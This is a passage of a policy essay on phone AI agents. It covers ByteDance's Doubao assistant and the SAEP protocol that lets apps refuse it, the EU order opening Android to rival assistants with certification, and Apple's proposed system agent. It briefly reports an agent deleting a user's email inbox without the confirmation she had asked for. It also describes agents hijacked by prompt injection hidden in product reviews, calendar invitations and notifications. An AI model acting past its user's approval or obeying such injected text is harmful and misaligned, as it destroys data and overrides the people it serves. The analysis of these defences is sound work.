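Other apps had different worries, which 吕 (2026) describes in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*. A messaging app has to protect private conversations, and a competitive game has to keep out software that plays for people. Shops may have to handle refunds when an agent orders the wrong thing. At the launch of the second Doubao phone, the manufacturer said that the assistant completed more than 80% of tasks in scenarios the company had chosen, so up to a fifth might fail. Many failures would be harmless, but a shop that never agreed to serve the agent would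 have to sort out some of them.

Critics thought the apps were mainly protecting their income. Someone who orders through Doubao doesn't see the shopping app's opening advertisement or browse its recommendations. At a forum in Beijing shortly after the launch, Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Zhou Jingping, chief security officer at the security company Knownsec, told Li and colleagues that internet companies see user data as their lifeline and don't want to give outside apps such powerful access. Ma argues that the real cause was rivalry. ByteDance already competes with Tencent for users' attention, and Doubao would let ByteDance decide which app gets each order.

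Rivalry with ByteDance is probably not the full explanation. A few weeks before the Doubao phone appeared, WeChat users reported that Tencent might have blocked Huawei's assistant from starting calls. If they were right, Tencent was already wary of outside agents, whether out of concern for security, a wish to keep control of its users, or both.

Varakantham suggested that agents and apps could coexist if agents paid to use the apps' interfaces or shared revenue with them. These payments could replace some of the apps' lost advertising income, but they would not help a bank identify who was making a transfer.

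### A second phone and a way to refuse

ByteDance wanted more manufacturers to carry Doubao, and Sacks wrote in March 2026 that it was exploring partnerships with Lenovo, Vivo and others. 虎嗅网 reported in July that approaches to Honor, Samsung and OPPO had failed, and that most leading manufacturers preferred to develop their own AI models. Because manufacturers can withhold system access, ByteDance could not offer an agent's full abilities on an OPPO phone without OPPO's agreement, even if that agent were the best in China.

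ZTE remained ByteDance's partner for the second Doubao phone, which went on sale to the general public on 16 September at a starting price of RMB 5,999 (TechNode, *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999*, 2026). Two days earlier, ByteDance had released a consumer version of the assistant, with phone operation as a beta feature, and a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP).

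SAEP lets an app developer decide what Doubao may do inside the app. The developer can forbid all screen automation or only parts of it, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content, according to 凤凰网's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). 证券时报's *豆包AI助手推出SAEP协议* adds that a developer can bar specific actions, such as publishing a post, deleting something or collecting daily rewards. Developers who don't want to write these rules into their apps can refuse by email.

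According to 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026), the system checks the agent's identity, the phone's basic security rules, the app's policy and the user's authorisation before Doubao acts. It then allows or blocks the action at the point where the agent would use the capability, so the restriction does not depend only on the AI model following the rules. The system also records who asked to do what, on which page and when, along with the rule it applied and the result.

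Suppose a supermarket app lets Doubao fill a basket but not open the checkout page. If the system works as ByteDance describes, it would block the purchase even if a malicious product review had hijacked the model. The record would show that the agent tried to reach the checkout, but not necessarily that the review caused the attempt.

Under SAEP, both the user and the app developer must agree before Doubao acts. During a 30-day notice period, Doubao could operate only system apps, apps from ZTE and ByteDance, and the few others that had expressly agreed, such as the ride-hailing service Caocao. After the period ended on 14 October, developers who had not refused were treated as having agreed, and Doubao began expanding to their apps in stages based on risk.

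Developers can still refuse at any time. ByteDance promises to respond within three working days and update its public list every Wednesday, according to 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026). Tencent has lawyers and security staff who follow such announcements, but a small developer who has never heard of SAEP now counts as having no objection, which is weak consent.

Even so, Doubao gives developers a clearer way to refuse than Google does with Computer Control.

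### The 155 refusals

吕 counted 151 apps on the list on the afternoon of 14 October. By late evening there were 155, and 中国宁波网 breaks them down by company.

| Developer | Apps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and related companies | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Tencent Meeting, Honor of Kings, the AI assistant Yuanbao |
| Alibaba and related companies | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, Amap, the AI assistant Qwen |
| Kuaishou and related companies | 14 | Kuaishou, a short-video app |
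| Meituan and related companies | 11 | Meituan, a food-delivery app |
| Ezviz and related companies | 7 | Apps for home cameras and other devices |
| Others | 34 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, Xiaohongshu, several banks, the three main telecoms operators |

Security explains some of these refusals well. Few people would want a hijacked agent to control their bank account or the camera in their living room. Security is a less convincing explanation for DeepSeek and Kimi, which are AI assistants themselves. Their users' conversations can be private, but they also have an obvious reason to keep out Doubao, a competitor. Kuaishou also competes with ByteDance's short-video app, Douyin. *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列* (杨, 2026) finds that most of the apps on the list belong to platforms that keep users within their own services, and names both security and control of traffic as motives.

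Amap, Alibaba's map app, shows that a developer can refuse screen automation and still want to work with agents. Sacks reports that Amap supports the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for AI models to call outside tools. Alipay has also built an entry point for agents to reach services such as food delivery. Both use structured app actions, which are safer than letting an agent tap around the whole app. They also let Alibaba decide which agents get access and on what terms.

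An app that refuses access under SAEP blocks only the agent. Owners can still install the app and use it by hand, but if they ask Doubao to order dinner through Meituan, they have to do the steps inside the app themselves, according to 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*. The apps that refused cover much of what people do on their phones every day, so the refusals remove much of the reason to buy the Doubao phone.

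The protocol does not bind app developers in return. In September, during the notice period, some owners of the new phone could not stay logged in to Honor of Kings, although Doubao was not supposed to operate the game then. ByteDance said it was discussing the problem with Tencent, whose rules forbid unauthorised outside software or systems in its games. An owner who never wanted an agent to play the game could lose access to it because of what the phone could do.

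### What Chinese rules require

SAEP is one company's policy and covers two phones. Another manufacturer could give its agent INJECT_EVENTS and ignore app developers' wishes. The documents Chinese authorities and standards bodies have issued so far do little to prevent this.

On the day the first phone launched, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee published guidelines on agent security. Under the guidelines, an agent must not imitate a user to get around an app's verification measures. The committee also refers to dual authorisation, the idea that both the user and the app should agree, but acknowledges that a robust system will take time to build. The guidelines are recommendations, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

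It is also unclear whether Doubao broke them. ByteDance said the assistant left identity checks to the user. But an app that checks whether taps come from a human is also doing a kind of verification, and Doubao's taps imitated a person's.

In May 2026 three government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued implementation opinions on AI agents. 东方财富网 reports that the document calls for managing agents' permissions, controlling their behaviour and improving the relevant laws. Chinese ministries usually use such opinions to set policy, and the opinions rank below laws and regulations. A general call to manage permissions does not settle whether an app developer may refuse an agent.

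China's filing requirement for generative AI had a more direct effect. A former ByteDance employee told 虎嗅网 that the hardware for the second phone was ready by about mid-June and lacked only the regulator's approval. On 15 July the Cyberspace Administration published completed filings for seven phone AI services, including those of Apple, Huawei and Nubia. Beijing's regulator announced the Doubao assistant's filing the same day. The state could therefore delay a phone agent, but these filings concern the AI service offered to the public and do not give it other companies' consent to use their apps.

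Agents that use the accessibility service raise the same question of consent. Sacks describes a study of six phones with AI agents by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank. The agents turned on accessibility permissions without notifying users, and could then read chat logs and bank card passwords. Some phones turned the service off after the task, but others left it on after ordering a ride. The researchers called the situation "rather chaotic", and privacy experts told them that phones should first notify users and get their consent, and let them switch the access off.

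Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, has proposed standards, possibly mandatory, under which an agent would pause and return control to the user before risky actions such as payments. A financial technology alliance has published recommendations for agents in banking. Either could reduce the damage from a mistaken or hijacked agent, but a bank would still have to decide whether to let the agent use its app.

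### Whether an app may refuse its user's agent

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in an American court over a similar dispute, alleging that the startup's browser-based agent, which shopped for users, violated Amazon's terms of service. Perplexity called Amazon a "bully" and argued that people have the right to use AI tools independently.

The question of consent closely resembles the one in the Doubao dispute. The customer has an account and has told the agent to buy the product, but the shop objects. The access is different. Perplexity's browser agent works on web pages that the browser itself has loaded, so Perplexity did not need a phone manufacturer to grant it control over other apps. A ruling on Amazon's terms would therefore leave open whether a manufacturer should be free to grant INJECT_EVENTS.

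Supporters of the user's right to choose can argue that the phone and its data belong to the user, who has already given the agent permission. A person may ask a relative to order groceries on their phone without the supermarket having a say. An agent may also be the only practical way for someone who cannot use their hands to operate an app. An app that refuses every agent shuts that person out, as a bank would if it rejected every unfamiliar accessibility service.

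App developers can answer that a user cannot give permission on behalf of other people. WeChat holds other people's messages, and a bank may have to deal with the losses from a fraudulent transfer. A flaw in a popular agent could also affect millions of accounts at once, while a relative helps one household.

These arguments support refusing certain actions better than they support refusing the agent altogether. A bank that cannot tell an agent from a thief has good reason to make the customer approve a transfer in person. A shop has a much weaker reason to stop an agent from reading out a price that anyone can see. SAEP lets developers make this distinction but doesn't require them to. Tencent can exclude ByteDance's agent from all 66 apps without showing that the agent is unsafe in any of them.

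The right to refuse also protects some developers more than others. Ma doubts that many apps would refuse a phone agent if Tencent made one, because they depend on WeChat for logins, payments and new customers. Giving every app this right would protect Tencent from ByteDance's agent far better than it would protect a small shop from Tencent's.

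## The European Union's order to open Android to rival assistants

ByteDance could put its agent on a phone because one manufacturer agreed to sign it. OpenAI can ask Samsung or Google for similar access to Android, but until 2026 no regulator had required either company to grant it. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, ordered Google to give rival AI services the same access to Android features that its own services have. The order covers all 27 EU countries, where about 60% of mobile users have an Android device.

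### Article 6(7) and its integrity exception

The order rests on Article 6(7) of the DMA, which obliges Google to let other companies' services use the hardware and software features that Android controls, free of charge and as effectively as Google's own services do. The Commission designated Android under the DMA in September 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), and Google has had to meet the resulting obligations since March 2024.

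Under the order, Google must give rival assistants the same access to Android that it gives Gemini, unless it can justify a restriction. For example, if Gemini can use Android to fill a grocery basket in the background, Google must let ChatGPT do it too.

The article lets Google restrict access to protect the integrity of Android and its features, but any restriction must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and Google must justify it. A consent screen that ignores taps made through an overlay should easily meet that standard, because it blocks a known attack and doesn't hinder honest rivals. Reserving the whole virtual window for Gemini would be much harder to justify, since Android can confine any assistant to the apps named for a session.

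Integrity is a narrower idea than security. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal analysis of the order, cites a 2025 decision about Apple in which the Commission interpreted the same article. The Commission found that EU legislators had considered letting platforms invoke cybersecurity and data protection as well, but rejected the idea.

Other laws still cover those concerns. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, points out that Google must obey privacy and cybersecurity law when it opens Android, and that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies to its rivals. OpenAI could break that law if ChatGPT misused a customer's messages. But under the Commission's 2025 interpretation, Google could not keep ChatGPT out merely because such misuse was possible.

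### From the April draft to the July decision

The Commission opened the case, DMA.100220, on 27 January 2026 as a specification proceeding, which spells out what a company must do to comply. The Commission has to finish it within six months. The proceeding does not assess whether Google has broken the law and cannot end in a fine, but its result is binding, and the Commission can investigate non-compliance separately.

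The European Commission published draft measures on 27 April. Its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* asked AI companies and device makers whether the measures would work and whether the deadlines were realistic. They had until 13 May, a little over two weeks, to comment on a redesign of some of Android's most sensitive functions.

The draft listed 13 features and set deadlines in early 2027. The final measures moved most deadlines to August 2027 and let Google require certification for five features. The Commission counts 11 features in the final version, while Wolters Kluwer counts 12. The difference seems to come from labelling, as the Commission now describes proactive suggestions as part of context-aware intelligence, and access to Google apps such as Gmail as part of structured on-device integration.

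### Six open features and five restricted ones

| Feature | What it lets an assistant do | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open when the user presses | Not required |
| Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own wake word, even with the display off | Not required |
| Ambient data | Receive continuous input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Not required |
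| System-level on-device models | Use AI models already on the phone, such as Google's Gemini Nano | Not required |
| On-device model implementation | Run its own models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's | Not required |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user is not looking | Not required |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate virtual window | Google may require it |
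| Structured on-device integration | Call functions that apps choose to expose | Google may require it |
| System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth or brightness | Google may require it |
| Centralised access to apps' data | Search data that apps store on the phone and choose to share | Google may require it |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen, location and other signals to make suggestions unprompted | Google may require it |

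Every feature requires the user's consent. Google must provide all 11 features free on its own and other manufacturers' Android devices, whether or not the user has made the rival assistant the default. It may not add needlessly cumbersome settings. When Google's own services get a new function in one of these areas, rivals must get it at the same time, according to the European Commission.

Device makers can still customise Android, preinstall apps and sell default positions, as long as they do not impede rivals' access. Samsung could keep promoting an assistant whose developer pays for the position, but it could not remove the functions that a downloaded competitor needs. Google has to do the engineering work and may not pass it on to device makers.

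App developers get less protection. With structured actions, both the app and the user choose what to share, but for screen automation the Commission mentions only the user's consent. A supermarket whose app Gemini can already operate may have to deal with several more agents, without the clear way to refuse that ByteDance gives developers in China. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a post on a technology blog, adds that an app could not offer its data to Gemini alone. Its example is the workplace messaging app Slack, whose developer might trust only Google's assistant.

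### Continuous data without a certificate

Google also asked the Commission to let it restrict the other six features. Bologa reports that the Commission declined, reasoning that rivals need only the access Google's own services have, but left Google free to ask again. Any outside app can request these features, whatever its purpose.

Kleidermacher and Liderman, the Google security managers, object most strongly to sharing the ambient data. They warn that any unvetted app could get "continuous, hidden background access" to microphones and screens. "Hidden" is an exaggeration, because the Commission applies the same conditions for consent and awareness to rivals as to Google. For example, if Android shows a marker when Gemini is listening, it can also show one for ChatGPT.

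The concern about continuous access is more serious. Apps can already record the screen, but Android makes the user approve each session and ends it when the phone locks. If Google's own services face no such interruptions, rivals need not face them either. A fake assistant could then ask for consent once and collect private messages and one-time codes for weeks, without having to tap anything itself.

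This makes the Commission's distinction hard to justify by risk alone. An app that watches the screen all day can learn much of what it would find by searching stored data, yet only the search may require a certificate.

Google can reduce the danger without breaking the rules by applying protections to every assistant, including its own. For example, it could keep password fields and banking screens out of the continuous stream. This would make Gemini somewhat less useful, but Google's willingness to accept that would be good evidence that the restriction was for security.

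### How an assistant gets certified

Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027, so that the Commission and other companies can comment. It must publish the final terms by 1 May and accept applications from that day. The terms must be objective and apply equally to everyone. They may cover privacy, security and integrity, but may not include commercial demands, such as a share of the applicant's revenue.

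The measures only outline the conditions, and Google has to turn them into tests. Wolters Kluwer quotes paragraph 125, which refers to reasoning abilities that let an assistant act on a user's intent autonomously. The assistant must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include prompt injection. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered vulnerabilities and have procedures for monitoring the assistant's resilience.

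Suppose that on 1 May 2027 OpenAI applies to have ChatGPT assessed. It can apply to Google or to an independent body, which the measures call a trusted certification authority. The assessment must finish within four weeks, so OpenAI should have an answer by 29 May. If ChatGPT passes, it becomes a "Qualified AI assistant" and can ask users for access to the five restricted features. Services that do not use AI go through a separate process.

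Google must deliver the features in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The one exception is letting several assistants listen for their wake words at once, which Google can delay until Android 19, and 1 August 2028 at the latest.

The four-week limit stops Google from delaying a competitor indefinitely. It should also be long enough to test an assistant with automated attacks like those Jin and colleagues used, but it leaves little time for a developer to fix a weakness and have the assistant tested again.

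Google's own services must meet the same eligibility conditions. If Google required more resistance to malicious messages than Gemini could achieve, it would have to lower the standard or exclude Gemini. This gives Google a reason to set fair conditions, provided that someone else tests Gemini.

Bologa proposes giving Google's assistant and its rivals the same tests. An assistant asked to rearrange a meeting would face a malicious invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a calendar permission that the user had withdrawn. Independent certifiers and the Commission would see which safeguards worked. The tests would also define "adequately hardened" clearly enough for a rejected applicant to dispute the decision.

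### Suspension and appeal

Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer objects that the measures do not set a standard for how strong the evidence must be and let Google decide what counts. Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, has wrongly flagged apps before.

It is also unclear whether the word "practices" covers a security weakness in an honest company's assistant, such as the one SafeBreach used to hijack Gemini through notifications. The word better fits a company secretly selling its users' messages. If the rule excludes security weaknesses, Google may have no quick way to stop attacks on a rival's assistant, but if it includes them, rivals can ask whether Google would apply the same rule to Gemini.

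A developer can appeal a certification decision, but Google appoints the body that hears the appeal, according to Wolters Kluwer. That body will be a poor check unless it can overrule Google quickly, because a developer who wins after six months may already have lost their users to Gemini.

### How much power Google keeps over the certifiers

Sources disagree about whether Google has oversight of the independent certifiers. Kleidermacher and Liderman write that the certifiers could give apps access "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". Wolters Kluwer, citing paragraph 134 of the measures, reports that Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certificates. Bologa also describes the certifiers as approved.

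The paragraph citation is the better evidence, and it means Google keeps considerable oversight. But Google seems to lack a veto over individual applications. Kleidermacher and Liderman ask for "final review" of outside assessments, which would make little sense if Google already had that power. On the most likely reading, an approved certifier could admit ChatGPT over Google's objection, and Google could then act only through suspension or revocation.

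This would still leave certifiers partly dependent on Google, which competes with their applicants. A certifier that needs Google's approval to stay in business has a reason not to upset it, and would also have a reason to please AI companies if they paid its fees. The grounds on which Google may reject or dismiss a certifier will therefore matter as much as the tests, and the draft terms should set them out.

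Twelve security specialists signed Kleidermacher and Liderman's call for more consultation. Several work for companies that test or certify products, including DEKRA, Applus+ Laboratories and TrustCB. They know the subject well, though their employers could earn money from testing agents. Some are less pessimistic than Google. Jose Ruiz of Applus+, for example, wrote that Europe can achieve both competition and cybersecurity.

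### The user's way around certification

Users can opt out of certification for a particular service on their own device, so they could give screen automation to an assistant that had failed the tests or never taken them. Kleidermacher and Liderman call loopholes like this "a gift to scammers".

The record of banking trojans supports them, since a criminal could write a tutorial for the bypass like the one victims in Taiwan followed. The post also cites $442 billion in worldwide scam losses in one year, but that figure covers all scams and does not show how much the bypass would add.

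The bypass is better compared with what criminals can already do through the accessibility service. Because of Computer Control's limits on permission prompts and locked phones, a trojan that used the bypass would in some respects be weaker than Klopatra. But it could be harder to notice, because it could work in a background window while the owner used the phone. If Google keeps closing off the accessibility service, criminals will have more reason to try the bypass.

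The argument for the bypass is that Google competes with the companies it certifies. If Google wrongly rejected ChatGPT, OpenAI could show its customers how to turn on the features anyway. The bypass also helps people whose tools may never go through certification, such as a hobbyist who runs an open-source assistant or a developer who makes an agent for a few disabled users.

It is a fairly weak check on Google, though. Every warning screen drives away some of an honest company's customers, and scammers can coach their victims past it. OpenAI could hardly build a mass-market product on a setting that Android labels dangerous. Independent certifiers and a quick appeal would help large rivals much more.

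Google could make the bypass harder to exploit by adding the same 24-hour wait it imposes for unregistered apps. The order forbids needless friction, so Google would have to show that the wait was necessary, but a wait for only uncertified assistants would be easier to defend than one for all assistants.

The terms also need to settle whether a user can bypass a suspension. If so, a criminal who had taken over a certified assistant could tell its users to turn it back on. If not, Google could use a suspension to remove the option that was supposed to protect users from its decisions. The terms could block the bypass during a short emergency suspension and restore it if Google failed to justify the suspension to an independent body.

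### Whether rivals need the access

Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economics think tank, supports access because people generally carry and use only one mobile device, so an AI company that cannot work properly on that device cannot reach its owner through another. Bruegel favours rules that apply in advance, because ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also supported the Commission's draft, arguing that exclusive system access for Google's AI services threatened competition and consumer choice.

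Google replies that competition is already strong. Kleidermacher and Liderman write that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and similar services on Android every day, all within the sandbox. This shows that rivals can attract people who want to ask questions or draft text, but the sandbox prevents them from competing to order groceries.

The disagreement is therefore about whether people will choose an assistant for what it can do on their phone. The Commission expects them to. There is little evidence so far, since Gemini's screen automation has been available for less than a year and only on a few recent phones. If the Commission is wrong, Google will have done expensive work and exposed users to some extra risk for little benefit, but if it is right, waiting for proof could give Gemini a lead that no later order would undo. That favours acting early, provided the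 extra security risk stays low.

ITIF, an American technology think tank, objects on legal grounds in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026). It argues that the Commission is using its designation of Android, an operating system, to promote competition in AI services, which ITIF considers an entirely separate market.

This objection is weak in general, because Article 6(7) exists to help services that run on an operating system. It is stronger where the order covers Google's own apps. For example, the order covers access to Gmail, which is not among the Google services that the Commission lists as designated. The Commission appears to answer that the duty applies only through the operating system's own integration channels, so Google may not reserve those channels for Gemini but need not give rivals everything in Gmail.

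EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), an April briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, proposed a compromise in which all apps would get ordinary access, but deep system access would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Users could grant or withdraw the access. The final order is similar in structure, but it puts Google in charge of certification, which does not cover continuous sensor data.

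Using the Cyber Resilience Act would reduce Google's power over its competitors. But a product can meet general security requirements and still follow instructions in a malicious calendar invitation. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that a European standard for AI security, published in December 2025, does not yet cover the risks particular to agents. EPICENTER's approach would need someone to write an additional test for hijacking.

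### Whether rivals will use the access

Daring Fireball predicts that Google will probably build everything the Commission has ordered but that no major assistant will use it. The DMA also led Apple to open iPhones to other companies' browser engines, the software that displays web pages, but no company has released one. The EU alone may be too small a market to justify the work.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that built a browser engine for European iPhones would have to maintain a separate version of its browser, but OpenAI already seems to be preparing ChatGPT to read the screen and send text messages on Android, so it may find deeper access easier to add. Daring Fireball's claim that Google may apply no checks to rival assistants is wrong because it overlooks certification.

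In another of its scenarios, Google removes Gemini's deep features from European phones, which would also leave Gemini and its rivals with equal access. Daring Fireball doubts that the order permits this. It expects new features to reach the EU late in any case, because Google would have to open each one to rivals on the day it launched.

Such a delay may have already begun. By 10 November 2026, Google had launched Gemini's screen automation in five countries, none of them in the EU. The order may be the reason, or Google may be expanding in stages.

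### The conflict with the Apple decision

In March 2025 the Commission told Apple how to open iOS to other companies' connected devices. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission held that Apple must not have discretion over which companies benefit, and that Article 6(7) did not require examining each company's circumstances. It also rejected lack of trust as a reason to exclude a company, because only Apple could judge whom it trusted and nobody else could verify that judgement.

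The Android order lets Google examine each assistant before giving it the most valuable features. The condition that developers stay informed about new vulnerabilities looks much like a question of trust. Wolters Kluwer calls the change a "blatant contradiction" and suggests the Commission probably sees agents as a different kind of risk from connected devices.

The evidence on hijacking supports that distinction. A stranger's product review can lead an assistant to change a delivery address, a risk that headphones don't pose. The conditions on developers also have a practical purpose, because someone has to keep testing an assistant after it receives its certificate.

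Greater risk does not settle the legal question, however, because Article 6(7) protects the integrity of Android and its features. A hijacked assistant that changes system settings arguably damages that integrity, but one that orders the wrong groceries in an isolated window leaves Android unchanged. The Commission could argue that integrity includes the sandbox, which these features let an assistant cross. When Wolters Kluwer published its analysis on 22 July, the Commission had released the measures but not its full reasoning.

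Both Google and its rivals could exploit the inconsistency. Google can ask why agents justify certification for five features but not for continuous microphone access. A rival that Google rejects can cite the Apple decision and ask why Google may judge rivals at all.

### How the Commission will check compliance

Google must report regularly on its progress over the next two years. The April draft would have required it to supply a version of every report for publication, including monthly ones. The final measures require a non-confidential version of only the final report on each feature, unless the Commission requests others. A rival may therefore learn of a poor design only after Google has finished it.

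Wolters Kluwer compares this to replacing a fire alarm with a police patrol. Companies that can read the reports can alert the Commission to problems. Otherwise, the Commission has to find the problems itself, with a limited staff.

The final measures also specify fewer of the programming interfaces that Google must provide, and more often describe the result it must achieve. A rival can test an interface by calling it and comparing what happens with the documentation, but it is harder to prove that access is less effective than Gemini's. However, if results are judged, Google cannot comply by publishing an interface that works badly.

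Numerical targets would make the results easier to check. In the Apple decision, the Commission set exact figures for the speed and delay of a Wi-Fi connection, but Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* found the April draft for Android less consistent about this. Such targets would work well for screen automation. If Gemini could skip Computer Control's pause after each tap and ChatGPT could not, users would notice that ChatGPT was slower without knowing that Android had caused it.

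### Google's challenge in court

On 28 September 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision, in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the case as T-639/26 and its status as under appeal. Google argues that the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for Europeans, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

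Google has also challenged a separate order to share search data with competitors. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google asked the court for provisional measures to suspend that order. An action for annulment does not by itself suspend a decision, so the Android deadlines stand unless the court intervenes. On 4 December, Bologa still gave 1 February 2027 as the date for the draft terms.

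A partial annulment could considerably change how much control the order leaves Google. If the court removed only the user bypass, Google would keep its power to certify rivals, and users could no longer get around its decisions. If the court removed the certification process but kept the access duties, Google would have to justify each restriction under the integrity exception, as Apple had to.

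## Apple's case for routing every request through the operating system

The July order applies only to Android, but Article 6(7) also covers the iPhone's operating system. The Commission has told Apple how to open iOS to other companies' connected devices, but has not issued a similar decision for AI assistants. Apple has proposed that rival assistants send requests to Apple's software, which would act for them, instead of operating other apps themselves. Apple has kept its new assistant, Siri AI, off European iPhones.

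### What a rival assistant can do on an iPhone

On an iPhone, each app's developer decides what Siri can do inside the app. A supermarket can use Apple's App Intents framework to write an action that adds a product to the basket, and Siri or the Shortcuts app can then call that action. ChatGPT can offer its own actions this way, but iOS gives it no general way to find and call the supermarket's. A user can connect the two apps in Shortcuts, for example with a routine that sends a recipe to ChatGPT and puts the ingredients on a shopping list. But the user has to build the routine in advance, so it doesn't help with requests they didn't foresee.

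The sandbox also stops ChatGPT from operating the supermarket's app through the screen. Apple (2026) notes that iOS also has no function for drawing one app's interface over another's, which rules out the overlays used in *Cloak and Dagger*. But apps can ask for access to particular kinds of data, such as the calendar. With that access, ChatGPT could move an appointment. It could then open a draft email to the guests, but the user would have to press "Send".

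iOS 27, which Apple released on 14 September 2026, seems to have widened the gap between Siri and its rivals. According to the preview *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, the new Siri would draw on the screen, messages and calendar, and carry out tasks with several steps, such as finding a photo, editing it and emailing it to a contact. Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported in March that Apple also planned to let more outside assistants plug into Siri, as ChatGPT already does. That would let Siri pass them questions, but it wouldn't let them operate other apps.

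Apple still treats direct control of other apps as off limits. Its *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) objects that launching Siri AI in Europe would require the company to let any assistant "directly control other installed applications".

### Apple's objections to the April draft

Apple set out its case on 13 May 2026, in its response to the Commission's consultation on Android. The measures would not bind Apple, but it warned that the same reading of the law could later be applied to iOS. Apple was not a neutral expert, as it had called for the repeal of the whole DMA eight months earlier (Apple, 2025).

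Apple was responding to the draft of 27 April, written before the Commission added the certification system for five features. Apple exaggerated when it wrote that the draft left user consent as Android's only protection. The draft allowed some vetting, as Apple acknowledged elsewhere in the same document. Independent third parties had to do the vetting, and Google's own services had to go through it too. It could cover only apps from Google Play, so it would have missed most banking trojans, which come from elsewhere.

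Apple has good evidence against relying on consent. It cites a 2025 survey by Yuhao Wu and colleagues of 205 people about granting permissions to AI agents. Nobody chose appropriate permissions for every type of data, and 90% granted too much. When an agent falsely described unnecessary data as required, 78.2% agreed to share it. The draft would have let developers ask for consent inside their own apps and in their own words, while telling Google to avoid unnecessary repeat prompts.

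Apple adds that users cannot accept a risk on behalf of their contacts, whose messages are also on the phone. Certification does not fully resolve these objections because it does not cover continuous data from the microphone and screen.

Apple then argues that only the operating system can enforce limits across apps. iOS controls which software can capture the screen and which functions an app can call, so it can prevent ChatGPT from looking at a banking app, whereas OpenAI can only promise that it won't. In one of Apple's examples, which involves no attacker, an agent called OpenClaw deleted the email inbox of a director at Meta in February 2026 because it had lost her instruction to wait for confirmation. The operating system could have prevented this by requiring her approval for a mass deletion.

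The research on hijacked agents supports this part of Apple's case. It is an argument for building limits into the operating system, but Apple also wants the platform owner to decide which assistants get access and what they may do. Android's Computer Control can confine an assistant to named apps without any AI model judging its requests.

Apple's claim about incentives is weaker. Apple argues that users hold the platform owner responsible for their safety, while other developers may profit from collecting data or keeping people in their apps. It cites a Mozilla study that found discrepancies between privacy labels and privacy policies in about 80% of the popular Google Play apps it examined. Another study found inconsistencies in the labels of 60% of about 100,000 apps listed on Google Play and Apple's App Store. Developers' descriptions of their own apps are unreliable, but Google and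 Apple published those descriptions in their stores.

Apple also cites a 2017 Burger King commercial that activated viewers' Google Home speakers by saying "OK Google". Google controlled both the speaker and the wake word, but that did not prevent the commercial from activating the speakers.

The platform owner also has an incentive to favour its own assistant. Scott Morton (2026) points out in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that when an operating system gives rivals worse access, its owner's assistant benefits even if it is no better than theirs.

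### Moving a meeting through the system agent

Apple's alternative is to build an AI agent, which it now calls the Trusted System Agent, into the operating system. Other assistants would send it their most sensitive requests in ordinary language, and it would carry out the parts that are permitted. Apple says users could summon rival assistants in ways equivalent to those for its own assistant, and that rivals would get an equivalent place on the screen.

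Apple had not built this software as of early July 2026, according to Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri*, which draws on a Financial Times report. Apple's submission describes the software in only a few paragraphs, so the following example fills in some details.

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT, "Move my meeting with the architect to Thursday and tell the guests." ChatGPT passes the request to the system agent, which searches the calendar and finds two meetings with the architect. The system agent could ask the user which one to move without giving ChatGPT any information about either, or it could send both titles to ChatGPT and let ChatGPT ask. Apple says the system agent would limit the data that reaches the other assistant, but doesn't say how strictly.

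The system agent then checks whether it may make the change. Apple says it would "require confirmation where appropriate", which here could mean a screen showing the new time, the guests' names and the message. Once the user approves, the system agent updates the calendar, sends the message and reports back to ChatGPT. ChatGPT never receives the guests' addresses or the rest of the calendar, whereas the calendar permission iOS offers today would let it read every appointment.

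Apple's submission does not mention a log of requests and how the system handled them. If the message went to the wrong people, the user would need a log to find out whether ChatGPT had made the wrong request or the system agent had misread a correct one. OpenAI would need the log to include refusals and delays to prove any claim that Siri was getting better treatment. The full log should stay on the phone because it would reveal whom the user meets and when, but OpenAI could receive the entries about its own requests with the personal details removed.

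### What Apple would control

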